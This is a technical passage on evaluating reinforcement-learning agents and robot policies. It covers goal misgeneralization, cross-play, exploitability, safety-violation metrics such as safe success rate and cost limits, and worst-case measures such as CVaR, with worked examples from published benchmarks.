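This distance heavily penalizes differences in timing. If two robots drive the same route at 1 m/s and one pauses for 5 seconds, it stays 5 m behind until the other stops. Dynamic time warping, which matches points in order but lets either trajectory pause, would give a distance of about zero. Which measure is better depends on whether the pause matters.

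Two batches of rollouts from the same agent also differ slightly by chance. An evaluator should measure the distance between them and ignore any distance between agents that is no larger. A large distance is neither good nor bad in itself, so the next step is to look at which regions or moments produced it.

### Moving the goal away from its cue

An agent can behave perfectly in every training level for the wrong reason. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, so this isn't reward hacking, and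 no measure computed on the training levels could have revealed it.

The test needs a baseline, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a crude policy that cycled between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point gap could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, so its score may not be evidence of even partial success.

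An agent can also miss the coin because it died or got stuck, which is a failure of skill and isn't evidence of what goal it was pursuing. The harness should therefore record whether the agent reached the goal first, the old cue first, or neither in each rollout.

More varied training helps, though the amount needed differs between tasks. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), however, found that in two of three maze games, ordinary training needed the goal to be separate from its cue in about 10% of levels. The third game needed about 1%. Training worked better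 with methods that keep returning to levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the maze where cheese usually lies in one corner, all of these methods worked when the goal and cue were separate in 1% of levels. In the most complex game, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts and did so badly.

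One test pair is weak evidence of an agent's general preferences. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour matters more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger version, with 108 agents, 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair, and found that shape usually mattered more.

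They also gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object 1 over object 2 is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly consistent, even though nothing in training required them to be. Preferences from a first round of training also persisted after a second round with a different goal, so anyone evaluating a retrained agent should include its old goals among the test objects.

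### Changing how the world responds

Changing the simulator's rules can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, which supports the second explanation. The critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different cues.

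Evaluators of robots often change friction, payload, motor strength or the delay between observation and action, or push the robot as it walks. It is best to vary one quantity over a range and plot each behavioural measure against it. An agent whose tracking error doubles when friction drops by 10% has probably overfitted its gait to the friction it was trained on.

Pausing the simulation while an agent chooses its next action can also affect how the agent behaves. In *RT-SAFE* (2026), Xu, Ren and colleagues had eight vision-language models, which take both images and text, steer a robot through a simulated city. In one version the simulation paused while a model chose its next action, and in the other it kept running. Success rates were similar, at 91.3% and 94.1%, but when the simulation kept running, the models moved differently and collided about twelve times as often.

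| Share of chosen actions | World paused | World moving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m moves | 32.7% | 15.2% |
| 2 m moves | 48.1% | 59.8% |
| 1 m moves | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The instructions for the moving world encouraged shorter actions in busy scenes, so the models may not have become cautious by themselves. The shift remained in six of the eight models after Xu and colleagues accounted for closer pedestrians and more frequent collision reports, which makes the instructions a likely cause.

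### Groups that share a simulator

When several agents pursue their own rewards in one simulator, no single agent's return describes the group. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) proposed four social measures for a game in which agents collect apples. Apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch with no apples left stays empty until the episode ends. An agent can also use a beam to remove another from play for 25 steps.

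Let $R_i$ be the return of agent $i$ out of $N$, let $t_i$ be the average time step at which it collects its rewards, and let $K$ be the total number of steps that agents spend out of play. Averaged over episodes, the measures are:

$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{\sum_i R_i}{T}, \qquad \text{Equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lvert R_i - R_j \rvert}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

$$\text{Sustainability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i, \qquad \text{Peace} = \frac{NT - K}{T}$$

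Efficiency is measured in apples per step, sustainability in time steps, and peace in agents, since it is the average number of agents in play. Equality has no unit. It is 1 when all agents collect the same amount and $1/N$ when one of $N$ agents collects everything, so a score of 0.5 is the worst possible for two agents but near the middle of the range for ten. In a 1,000-step episode, a steady harvest gives a sustainability of about 500, and stripping the map early gives much less.

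Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents collected apples poorly and the apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the supply, and at the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to use a beam to remove one another from play. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment. With the beam disabled, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. Someone who tracked only efficiency would have seen a full recovery without seeing that it depended on agents removing one another.

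### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together on a shared task can develop private conventions, such as always passing plates on the left, and then do well together but badly with anyone else. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) showed this in a kitchen game based on Overcooked, where agents trained with copies of themselves did much worse when paired with a model of human play.

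Cross-play tests for this without human data. The evaluator trains several pairs of agents independently, swaps partners between pairs, and compares the mean return of the mixed pairs with that of the original pairs. The table combines results from *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026).

| Kitchen | Agents | Own partner | Partner from another run |
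|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room (original game) | Trained with copies | 259 | 257 |
| Counter Circuit (original game) | Trained with copies | 163 | 59 |
| Counter Circuit (original game) | Trained with copies, varied starts | 184 | 140 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple (OvercookedV2) | Trained with copies | 154 | −55 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple (OvercookedV2) | Trained with copies, varied starts | 156 | −17 |
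| Grounded Coordination, simple (OvercookedV2) | Programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 |

A low cross-play score can result from agents meeting unfamiliar situations as well as from clashing conventions. Gessler and colleagues trained each agent only with its own copy, but started some episodes from situations that had come up in mixed pairs. In Counter Circuit, this removed more than half of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, so unfamiliar situations had caused much of the gap. The gap stayed large in OvercookedV2, which they designed so that this remedy would not be enough.

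In the last kitchen, the ranking reverses in cross-play, where agents are paired with partners from other runs. With their own partners, the agents trained with copies of themselves beat the policies that GPT-6 Astra, a language model, wrote as code. In cross-play, the coded policies perform almost as well as before, but the trained agents fail completely.

Programs from separate runs of one language model may still share behaviors that a human partner lacks, so Chirra and colleagues treat a high cross-play score as necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also tests agents with human partners, who play 200 steps with each agent and then answer questions about how the coordination felt.

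### Opponents trained against the agent

In competitive games, a strong record against a fixed set of opponents can hide a weakness that none of them happens to exploit. Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could gain. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, use a common version called NashConv:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = u(\text{BR}(\pi_2), \pi_2) - u(\pi_1, \text{BR}(\pi_1))$$

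Here $u$ is player 1's expected payoff, and $\text{BR}(\pi_i)$ is the opponent's best response to policy $\pi_i$. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. Their mean payoff is 0, which looks balanced, but an opponent who always plays paper would win half the games and lose a quarter, gaining 0.25 per game. NashConv is therefore 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.5. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divides by the number of players, which would give 0.25 here.

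In large games nobody can compute the best response to an agent, so evaluators freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) did this to KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and the trained opponent won 97% of games against one version. KataGo's developer then added positions from this attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the defended program never lost to the old opponent. The opponent then trained further against the defended program, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had, and won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. Giving KataGo more time to search weakened such attacks but did not stop them, and a later version lost 56% of games to a newly trained opponent even with 65,536 search steps per move.

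A trained opponent gives a lower bound on how much any opponent could gain against the agent, since a better one might gain more. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) builds three opponents by different methods and reports the most successful. An opponent that never wins a game has nothing to learn from, so the agent may look safer than it is.

### Watching rollouts

Metrics cover only what somebody thought to measure. Nkhumise calls watching the trained agent "imperative" because rewards do not always represent the desired behaviour, and several of the cases above support this. Armstrong and colleagues saw their CoinRun agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. In *Approximate exploitability* (2020), a trained opponent beat a version of the Go program AlphaZero almost every time by exploiting the way computer Go counts dead stones. Human players would have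 scored those games as wins for AlphaZero.

Watching the agent can also explain its success rate. Xu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate an expert in their simulated city. It succeeded in 34.4% of rollouts when it always took its most probable action, and in 87.5% when it sampled actions according to their probabilities. A manual review showed that at crossings with signals, the policy gave waiting only a slightly higher probability than moving, so always taking the most probable action could leave it waiting forever.

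People watching rollouts miss things and see what they expect. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of rollouts, a viewer who watches 20 random ones has a 36% chance of never seeing it. Videos chosen for a presentation are worse evidence than a random sample. Viewers should watch a random sample without knowing which agent they are seeing, and at least two people should label the same rollouts.

Raw agreement between viewers can flatter them. Suppose two people each label 10% of rollouts as "hesitant" and agree on 90% of all rollouts. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

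$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With agreement at 0.44, the viewers probably need a clearer definition of "hesitant" before anyone compares agents on it.

Models that judge video can label far more rollouts than people can, but they have the same problem, and it is harder to notice. For example, the visual judge in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments looked accurate overall but could barely tell successes from wrong-drawer failures. Such judges often receive only a few frames. If a judge receives eight evenly spaced frames from a one-minute rollout, a two-second stumble has about a 77% chance of falling between them. Before relying on a model, an evaluator should compare its labels with human labels or simulator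 records separately for each kind of failure.

Both kinds of viewer are most useful for finding behaviour that code can then measure. For example, once someone has noticed the robot waiting at green lights, the harness can measure how long it waits in every rollout.

### Fixing the measures beforehand

With so many measures to choose from, an evaluator may find one on which their favourite agent wins by chance. If two agents behave equally well and the evaluator tests 20 independent measures at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

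The remedy is to write down each measure before running the agents, with its formula, the rollouts it covers, the difference that would matter and the direction that counts as good. The direction can be hard to choose. Wang and colleagues marked fewer lane changes as better, so the A2C agent scored best on that measure because it could hardly change lanes. Counting more lane changes as better would reward pointless weaving. Two narrower measures avoid the problem, and lower is better for both: the number of lane changes that bring no gain in speed, and the seconds spent behind a slower car while the next lane is free.

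Some measures are best within a certain range, such as a robot's distance from the people it passes. For others, such as peace in the apple game, there is no agreement on whether higher or lower values are better, so they belong in the report as descriptions of behavior.

Evaluators can still look for unexpected behavior. If a viewer notices something odd after the results are in, the evaluator can define a measure for it and apply that measure to new rollouts, or to newly trained policies if the claim is about a training method.

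## Counting safety violations alongside success

Fewer collisions are clearly better, whereas it is less clear whether an agent should make more or fewer lane changes. Evaluators still have to decide what counts as a violation and what to divide the count by. A poor choice can make a reckless agent look careful, and an agent that does nothing often looks safest.

### Costs, violations and safe success

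The usual method is to have the simulator return a cost alongside the reward at each step, often 1 if the agent is breaking a safety rule and 0 otherwise. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects dozens of simulated environments that do this, in which a robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area, touches a pillar, displaces a vase or moves too fast. Because the cost is kept separate from the reward, a robot cannot make up for a collision by delivering more parcels.

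| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Cost return | Sum of the costs in a rollout, averaged over rollouts |
| Cost rate | Sum of all costs divided by the number of steps, often over the whole of training |
| Violation rate | Share of rollouts with at least one violation |
| Violations per exposure | Number of violations divided by kilometres, hours or risky situations |
| Severity | How far the agent went past a limit, such as newtons above a maximum force |
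| Safe success rate | Share of rollouts that succeed without a violation |
| Unsafe success rate | Share of rollouts that succeed with at least one violation |

Every successful rollout either contains a violation or does not, so

$$\text{success rate} = \text{safe success rate} + \text{unsafe success rate}$$

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in 80 of 100 rollouts, and collides with something in 30 of the successes and 5 of the 20 failures. Its safe success rate is 50%, its unsafe success rate is 30% and its violation rate is 35%. Some papers instead report the share of successes that are unsafe, which is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, and is easy to confuse with the unsafe success rate.

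Readers cannot calculate the safe success rate from the success rate and violation rate alone. With 80% success and 35% violations, it could be anywhere from 45%, if every violation occurred in a successful rollout, to 65%, if every failed rollout contained a violation. The harness therefore has to record both outcomes for each rollout.

### Choosing an agent under a cost limit

Keeping cost and reward apart leaves the evaluator with two numbers and no way to choose between a productive agent and a careful one. Research on safe reinforcement learning usually settles this with a limit $d$. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return $J_R$ among those with an expected cost return $J_C$ within the limit:

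$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The formal version usually discounts both sums.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compared five methods on SafetyPointCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot earns reward for moving along a circle and incurs a cost for crossing walls that cut off part of it. The cost limit was 25. The results come from ten test episodes and three seeds per method.

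| Method | Return | Cost return | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 57.54 | 182.40 | No |
| SAC-LB | 44.48 | 119.53 | No |
| CPO | 35.52 | 13.23 | Yes |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.78 | 74.73 | No |
| WCSAC | 1.26 | 92.67 | No |

The Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward, and the weight rises while the cost is over the limit. CPO (constrained policy optimization) restricts each update to policies that it predicts will stay within the limit. SAC-Lagrangian has by far the highest return, but its cost is more than seven times the limit. CPO ranks first because it is the only method within the limit.

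The choice of 25 as the limit matters very little in this case. CPO would win under any limit from 13.23 up to 119.53, and it beats TRPO-Lagrangian and WCSAC on both measures, so rejecting those two requires no limit. An evaluator who put the cost back into the reward would instead have to choose a penalty per unit of cost, and CPO would beat SAC-Lagrangian only if that penalty were above 0.13 points. Some driving scores use infraction penalties of this sort, which also require someone to decide how heavily to penalize a collision.

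The convention can't be used to choose an agent when every agent exceeds the cost limit. On a related task, SafetyPointGoal1, all five methods exceeded it, with costs from 27.07 to 64.60, and the method with the lowest cost had a negative return.

A pass mark also exaggerates small differences. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of eight simulated tasks, each at three difficulty levels, and it too counts an agent as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. Many safe-learning algorithms steer their cost towards the limit, so they often end up close to it. On the easiest level of one navigation task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at 24.9. Only PPO-Lagrangian counts as safe, although the two costs differ by just 0.2. Reporting the cost with its uncertainty would be more informative than reporting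 a pass or fail.

The same limit can be strict in one task and lenient in another. A CRAX episode lasts 200 steps when a robot arm reaches for a target and 2,000 when a humanoid runs, so a limit of 25 allows the arm ten times as much cost per step. On the easiest level of two other tasks, even ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, stayed within the limit, so passing there is no evidence that a safety method works. And since the limit applies to an average, an agent can meet it despite a few disastrous episodes if it has enough clean ones.

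### Violations during training

These costs all describe the finished agent. If the agent learned in a simulator, someone deciding whether to use it can ignore its collisions during training. But if a robot will learn, or continue learning, in the real world, the evaluator needs to know how the algorithm behaves while it trains.

Tomilin and colleagues measure this with cumulative violation. If $C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ training steps, then over training from $T_0$ to $T_1$

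$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\bigl(C(t)-d,\ 0\bigr)\,dt$$

A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by 50% on average. Periods below the limit do not offset periods above it, so staying below the limit in the second half of training cannot cancel out violations in the first half.

In one CRAX task, a humanoid robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four algorithms as they trained on the easiest level. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. P3O finished at a cost of 19.3, although its average overshoot during training was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS never exceeded the cost limit, but it barely learned to run. Its final return was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

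A sum of costs also treats one long violation like many brief ones. Eckel and colleagues therefore look at the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost. Training alternates between collecting a batch of rollouts and updating the policy. For each batch $D$ they compute

$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}$$

where $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest such run in rollout $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the length of the rollout. They average this separately over each third of training, and in their results they keep only the worst 10% of batches. They call the average EMCC, for expected maximum consecutive cost steps. A value of 0.5 means that the longest violation lasted half the episode.

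EMCC can distinguish between algorithms that have the same cost rate. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a small navigation task that Eckel and colleagues designed, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, meaning that CPO's violations were shorter. After training, however, CPO had a cost return of 8.28, which exceeded the limit of 5, while WCSAC had a cost return of 0.01.

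This measure takes the worst rollout in each batch, but the batches differed in size. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the three SAC-based methods collected one. The worst of 20 episodes will usually look worse than a single episode, so the comparison is biased against CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO's lower value on Circle2D is convincing despite this bias. The conclusion that TRPO-Lagrangian trained more dangerously than SAC-Lagrangian on SafetyPointCircle1 is much less convincing, especially as TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was only half as high.

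An agent can also keep its violations short by driving quickly through the forbidden area. TRPO-Lagrangian did this on three levels of Circle2D, where it took the shortest path to the target and had the lowest EMCC late in training. But its final cost was well over the limit, so Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC and final cost together.

### Low violation rates that mean little

An agent can keep its cost low without learning the task, as happened at the hardest level of CRAX's Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk forward while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Five algorithms kept the cost below 2, but their agents had not learned to walk under the restriction, and none earned a return above 0.1. The other three algorithms earned between 15.6 and 17.5, at costs above 100. In CRAX, the safe agent with the highest return wins, so P3O got one of its three wins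 at this level with a return of 0.1.

Safety violations are counted only until an episode ends, so an agent whose episodes end early can have a low cost per episode even if it violates the limit often. In SafetyHopperVelocity, a one-legged robot has to hop forward below a speed limit, and an episode can end early. During the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. In a hypothetical case, a robot that breaks the speed limit on 20 of its 40 steps and then falls has a cost of 20, while one that breaks it on 30 of 1,000 steps has a cost of 30. The first robot has the lower cost, but it was speeding on 50% of its steps, compared with 3% for the second. Dividing cost by the number of steps corrects for episode length, but an agent can lower its cost per step by idling.

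Failing early has the same effect when the danger comes late in the task. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 simulated tasks for a robot arm, each with a hazard and at least one safe way to reach the goal. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on the can. If it simply moves the can, the bottle falls, but the usual success condition is still met. Other tasks put the hazard along the route or in the final placement, such as an orange that rolls off its plate. To catch such delayed accidents, the simulation continues for five seconds after the robot reaches the goal.

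Of the four policies tested, GR00T had the lowest violation rate on the final-placement tasks (39%), but also the lowest success rate over the whole benchmark (10.6%) and the lowest safe success rate (2.2%). Its violation rate was probably low because it dropped or missed many objects before it could place them badly.

### How many successes are unsafe

Across the four SafeStage policies, 33.74% of rollouts succeeded, but only 9.84% succeeded safely. The other 23.90% succeeded unsafely, so about 71% of successes were unsafe. The policies did worst when the hazard was present at the start, as with the bottle on the can. Only 3.83% of those rollouts succeeded safely, compared with 17.10% when the hazard was along the route.

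The unsafe success rate is a poor target by itself because it can fall when policies get worse at their tasks. Luo and colleagues also ran SafeStage with instructions that described the hazard and the precaution to take, and the policies mostly became worse at the tasks. Unsafe successes fell from 23.90% to 16.11% of rollouts, but safe successes also fell, from 9.84% to 5.91%, and the unsafe share of successes rose slightly, to 73%.

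SafeStage uses tasks built around hazards, so its rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds safety checks to two existing benchmarks without changing the tasks. Its eight kinds of rule prohibit, for example, contact forces above 200 N, moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm and tilting a carried object by more than 15°. On LIBERO-Goal, one of the four sets of tabletop tasks in the benchmark LIBERO, 18 policies averaged a 94.7% success rate, but only 68.3% of rollouts were free of violations.

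The next table covers all four sets. Subtracting the unsafe success rate from the success rate gives the safe success rate.

| Policy | Success | Rollouts without a violation | Unsafe success | Safe success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 97.9% | 80.9% | 17.5% | 80.4% | 0.107 |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 80.6% | 0.104 |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% | 75.2% | 0.147 |
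| InternVLA-M1 | 96.4% | 81.5% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.118 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 70.2% | 0.169 |
| OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 58.6% | 0.174 |

π0.5 and InternVLA-M1 are nearly level on success, but π0.5 ranks eleventh of the 18 policies on rollouts without a violation, while InternVLA-M1 ties for second. OpenVLA-7B has the lowest unsafe success rate of all 18, mainly because it fails so often.

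Many of the policies in these manipulation benchmarks learned by imitating demonstrations, and only two of the 18 LIBERO policies were trained with reinforcement learning. The results therefore illustrate how the measures work but are very weak evidence about how safe reinforcement learning agents are.

GR00T-N1.7 beats OpenVLA-7B on safe success but has more rollouts with a violation. Safe success is the better main metric for someone choosing a robot, since a robot that fails safely still hasn't done the task. However, it doesn't measure what happens in failed rollouts. A robot that stops when it gets stuck can have the same safe success rate as one that smashes a glass. In the LIBERO and kitchen rollouts combined, 58% of failures contained a violation, compared with 22% of successes, so reports have to include the violation rate alongside safe success.

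Severity distinguishes a contact of 201 N from one of 500 N, which count equally in all the rates. Fan and colleagues set a threshold and a severe level for each kind of rule, and score a violation by

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{amount above the threshold}}{\text{severe level} - \text{threshold}}\right)$$

The severe level for contact force is 400 N, so a contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5 and one of 500 N scores 1. Each rollout gets the score of its worst violation, and the severity in the table is the average over all rollouts, with safe ones counting as 0. Some violations, such as the arm touching itself, have no natural scale. A rollout with self-contact scores 1, which accounts for about 0.07 of OpenVLA-7B's average severity of 0.174. The score is useful for ranking, but a severity of 0.1 does not correspond to any particular amount of damage.

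Success and safety diverge more in the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa-365. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of nine policies, at 81.9%, but ranked sixth in the share of rollouts without a violation, at 50.1%. π0 had the lowest rate of unsafe successes, at 12.3%, but the highest violation severity.

### Dividing by the number of risky situations

An agent that handles more objects has more opportunities to drop one. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, allow for this by counting triggered events, which are the situations where a safety rule comes into play. For example, each release of an object is a triggered event for the rule that a released object must settle. With $V$ violations in $N$ triggered events, the measure is

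$$\frac{V}{N}$$

The evaluation covered seven policies on 40 LIBERO tasks and five of them on 50 RoboCasa365 kitchen tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. On LIBERO, violations per triggered event fell sharply as success rose, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365 the correlation was +0.66, which is not statistically significant with five policies. We therefore can't assume that more successful policies are safer in kitchens, though this is too little evidence to conclude that they are more dangerous.

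The LIBERO correlation may also depend heavily on one policy. OpenVLA had the worst collision results in SafeManip, and in Fan and colleagues' tests it succeeded in only 69% of LIBERO rollouts, compared with about 94% or more for π0, π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Cosmos. A single outlier with low success and poor collision results can produce a strong correlation even if the other policies show no clear pattern.

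Dividing violations by exposure can change the explanation for a result. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of GR00T N1.5 trained on different data. From the weakest version to the strongest, the success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations and triggered events both fell by 26%. The number of violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, so the strongest version got into fewer risky situations but handled each one about as badly as the weakest did.

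Training on demonstrations of the test tasks halved the number of collision and contact situations but left the violation rate, $V/N$, unchanged. Whether that counts as safer depends on the question. The unchanged rate is informative for an engineer trying to improve the robot's grip. The owner of the kitchen cares about the number of broken plates, and avoiding a risky situation is often the best way to handle it. Because $V/N$ does not reflect this reduction in risky situations, evaluators should report $V$ and $N$ as well as their ratio. In the main comparison, ranking the policies by violations per triggered event gave the same order as ranking them by how often they broke a rule that applied.

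The number of triggered events is a poor measure of how far an agent got. In RoboCasa365 tasks of similar complexity, failed rollouts triggered more events than successful ones because the robot kept dropping things and trying again, but they triggered fewer distinct rules. Huang and colleagues therefore report coverage, the share of the rules triggered in human demonstrations of a task that the agent's rollout also triggers. An agent with few violations and low coverage has not faced most of the hazards.

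Fan and colleagues used a simpler check for inactivity, looking for violation-free failures in which the robot never touched anything. Of 81 combinations of policy and task set, 70 had none, and the highest share was 7.2%. This rules out robots that stand still, but not ones that fail before reaching the difficult part.

### Who writes the rules

Evaluators have to choose the limits that define a violation, such as 200 N of force or 5 mm of movement for a salt shaker. Fan and colleagues took their limits from safety standards, hardware specifications and earlier benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues drew on a US workplace safety manual and the US Food Code. Using outside sources makes it harder to choose limits that favour a particular agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the limits suit the task. The 200 N figure comes from a standard for contact between robots and people, and there are no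 people in these simulations. A wine glass would probably break well below 200 N, and a cupboard door might survive more.

The results depend heavily on the force limit. Halving it to 100 N lowers the average share of LIBERO rollouts without a violation from 78.1% to 60.9%, and raising it to 500 N increases the share to 87.0%. Fan and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable under moderate changes, which is true on average. At 500 N, however, the policy with the most violation-free rollouts changed in all five sets of tasks, if a new tie counts as a change. As with success thresholds, ranking first is weak evidence that an agent is the safest if the winner changes with the limit.

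A policy's safety ranking can also depend on the rules used. OpenVLA was the worst of seven policies on collisions in SafeManip. Under SafeVLA-Bench's rules, 77.4% of its LIBERO rollouts were violation-free, compared with 77.1% for Cosmos, although OpenVLA succeeded far less often.

Sometimes a safety rule conflicts with the task. Putting a bottle into a wine rack requires tilting it, so Fan and colleagues switch off the tilt rule for the whole episode, which means a dangerous tilt on the way to the rack goes uncounted. In a kitchen task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a rule. Perhaps no policy has learned to do the task gently enough, or perhaps it can't be done within the limits. A human demonstration that obeys every rule would show that it can. SafeStage avoids this problem by including only tasks for which a safe solution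 had been found.

### What a detector misses

Violation counts also miss hazards that a benchmark does not check. The rules in SafeVLA-Bench do not cover heat, spilled liquid or distance from people. SafeStage checks one assigned hazard per task, so a robot that moves a bottle safely and then knocks over a lamp may still count as a safe success.

The number of brief violations counted depends on the detector's settings. On LIBERO, the typical violation of the force limit lasted a single control step, or 50 milliseconds. When Fan and colleagues required the force to stay above 200 N for two consecutive steps, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% of those on RoboCasa-365 disappeared. Some of these may have been errors in the simulated physics, but a real impact can also last only 50 milliseconds.

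Evaluators comparing a detector with human judgement need to check passes as well as alarms. Huang and colleagues reviewed all 81 violations their detector found in human demonstrations and confirmed every one. They reviewed only 19 passes, also without finding an error. By the Wilson interval, 19 correct passes out of 19 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 83%, so the detector could still be missing a fair number of violations. The SafeStage check was more balanced. People labelled 240 videos without seeing the detector's output, and the detector caught 98.8% of the rollouts they had marked as unsafe. When it raised an alarm, they agreed 95.8% of the time. Even so, the human labels may also miss contacts too brief to see on video.

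A safety check that never records a violation needs its own test. In SafeVLA-Bench, no rollout broke the limit on joint torque or the rule against letting a held object slip. All the policies may have been safe in these respects, the limits may be too lenient, or the code may not work. An evaluator can rule out broken code by scripting the robot to break each rule and checking that the harness records the violation.

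## Spread and worst cases across episodes and training runs

Suppose two delivery robots make ten trips each. Robot A commits one safety violation on every trip, while robot B commits none on the first nine trips and ten on the last. Both average one violation per trip, so a table of means would not show this difference.

Scores vary between rollouts of one policy, between training runs with different seeds, and over time within a single training run. Which variation matters depends on the decision. A company that trains thirty policies and deploys the best one can discard the failed runs, but it can't discard the deployed robot's bad trips. A team that retrains its robot every month also has to worry about bad training runs. If a robot keeps learning after deployment, the people around it are exposed to every drop in its performance.

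### Conditional value at risk

The usual measure of worst cases is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For $n$ rollouts, the evaluator sorts the costs from highest to lowest and averages the top $k = \alpha n$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{C_{(1)} + C_{(2)} + \dots + C_{(k)}}{k}$$

With ten trips and $\alpha = 0.1$, only the worst trip counts, so CVaR is 1 for robot A and 10 for robot B. For returns, where low values are bad, the evaluator averages the lowest ones instead.

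Which robot is safer depends on how violations cause damage. Robot A commits a violation on all ten of its trips, and B on only one. If a single violation ruins a delivery, A has ruined ten deliveries and B one, so the violation rate is the better measure. If damage builds up within a trip, so that ten knocks break what one would only scratch, B is worse, and CVaR is the better measure.

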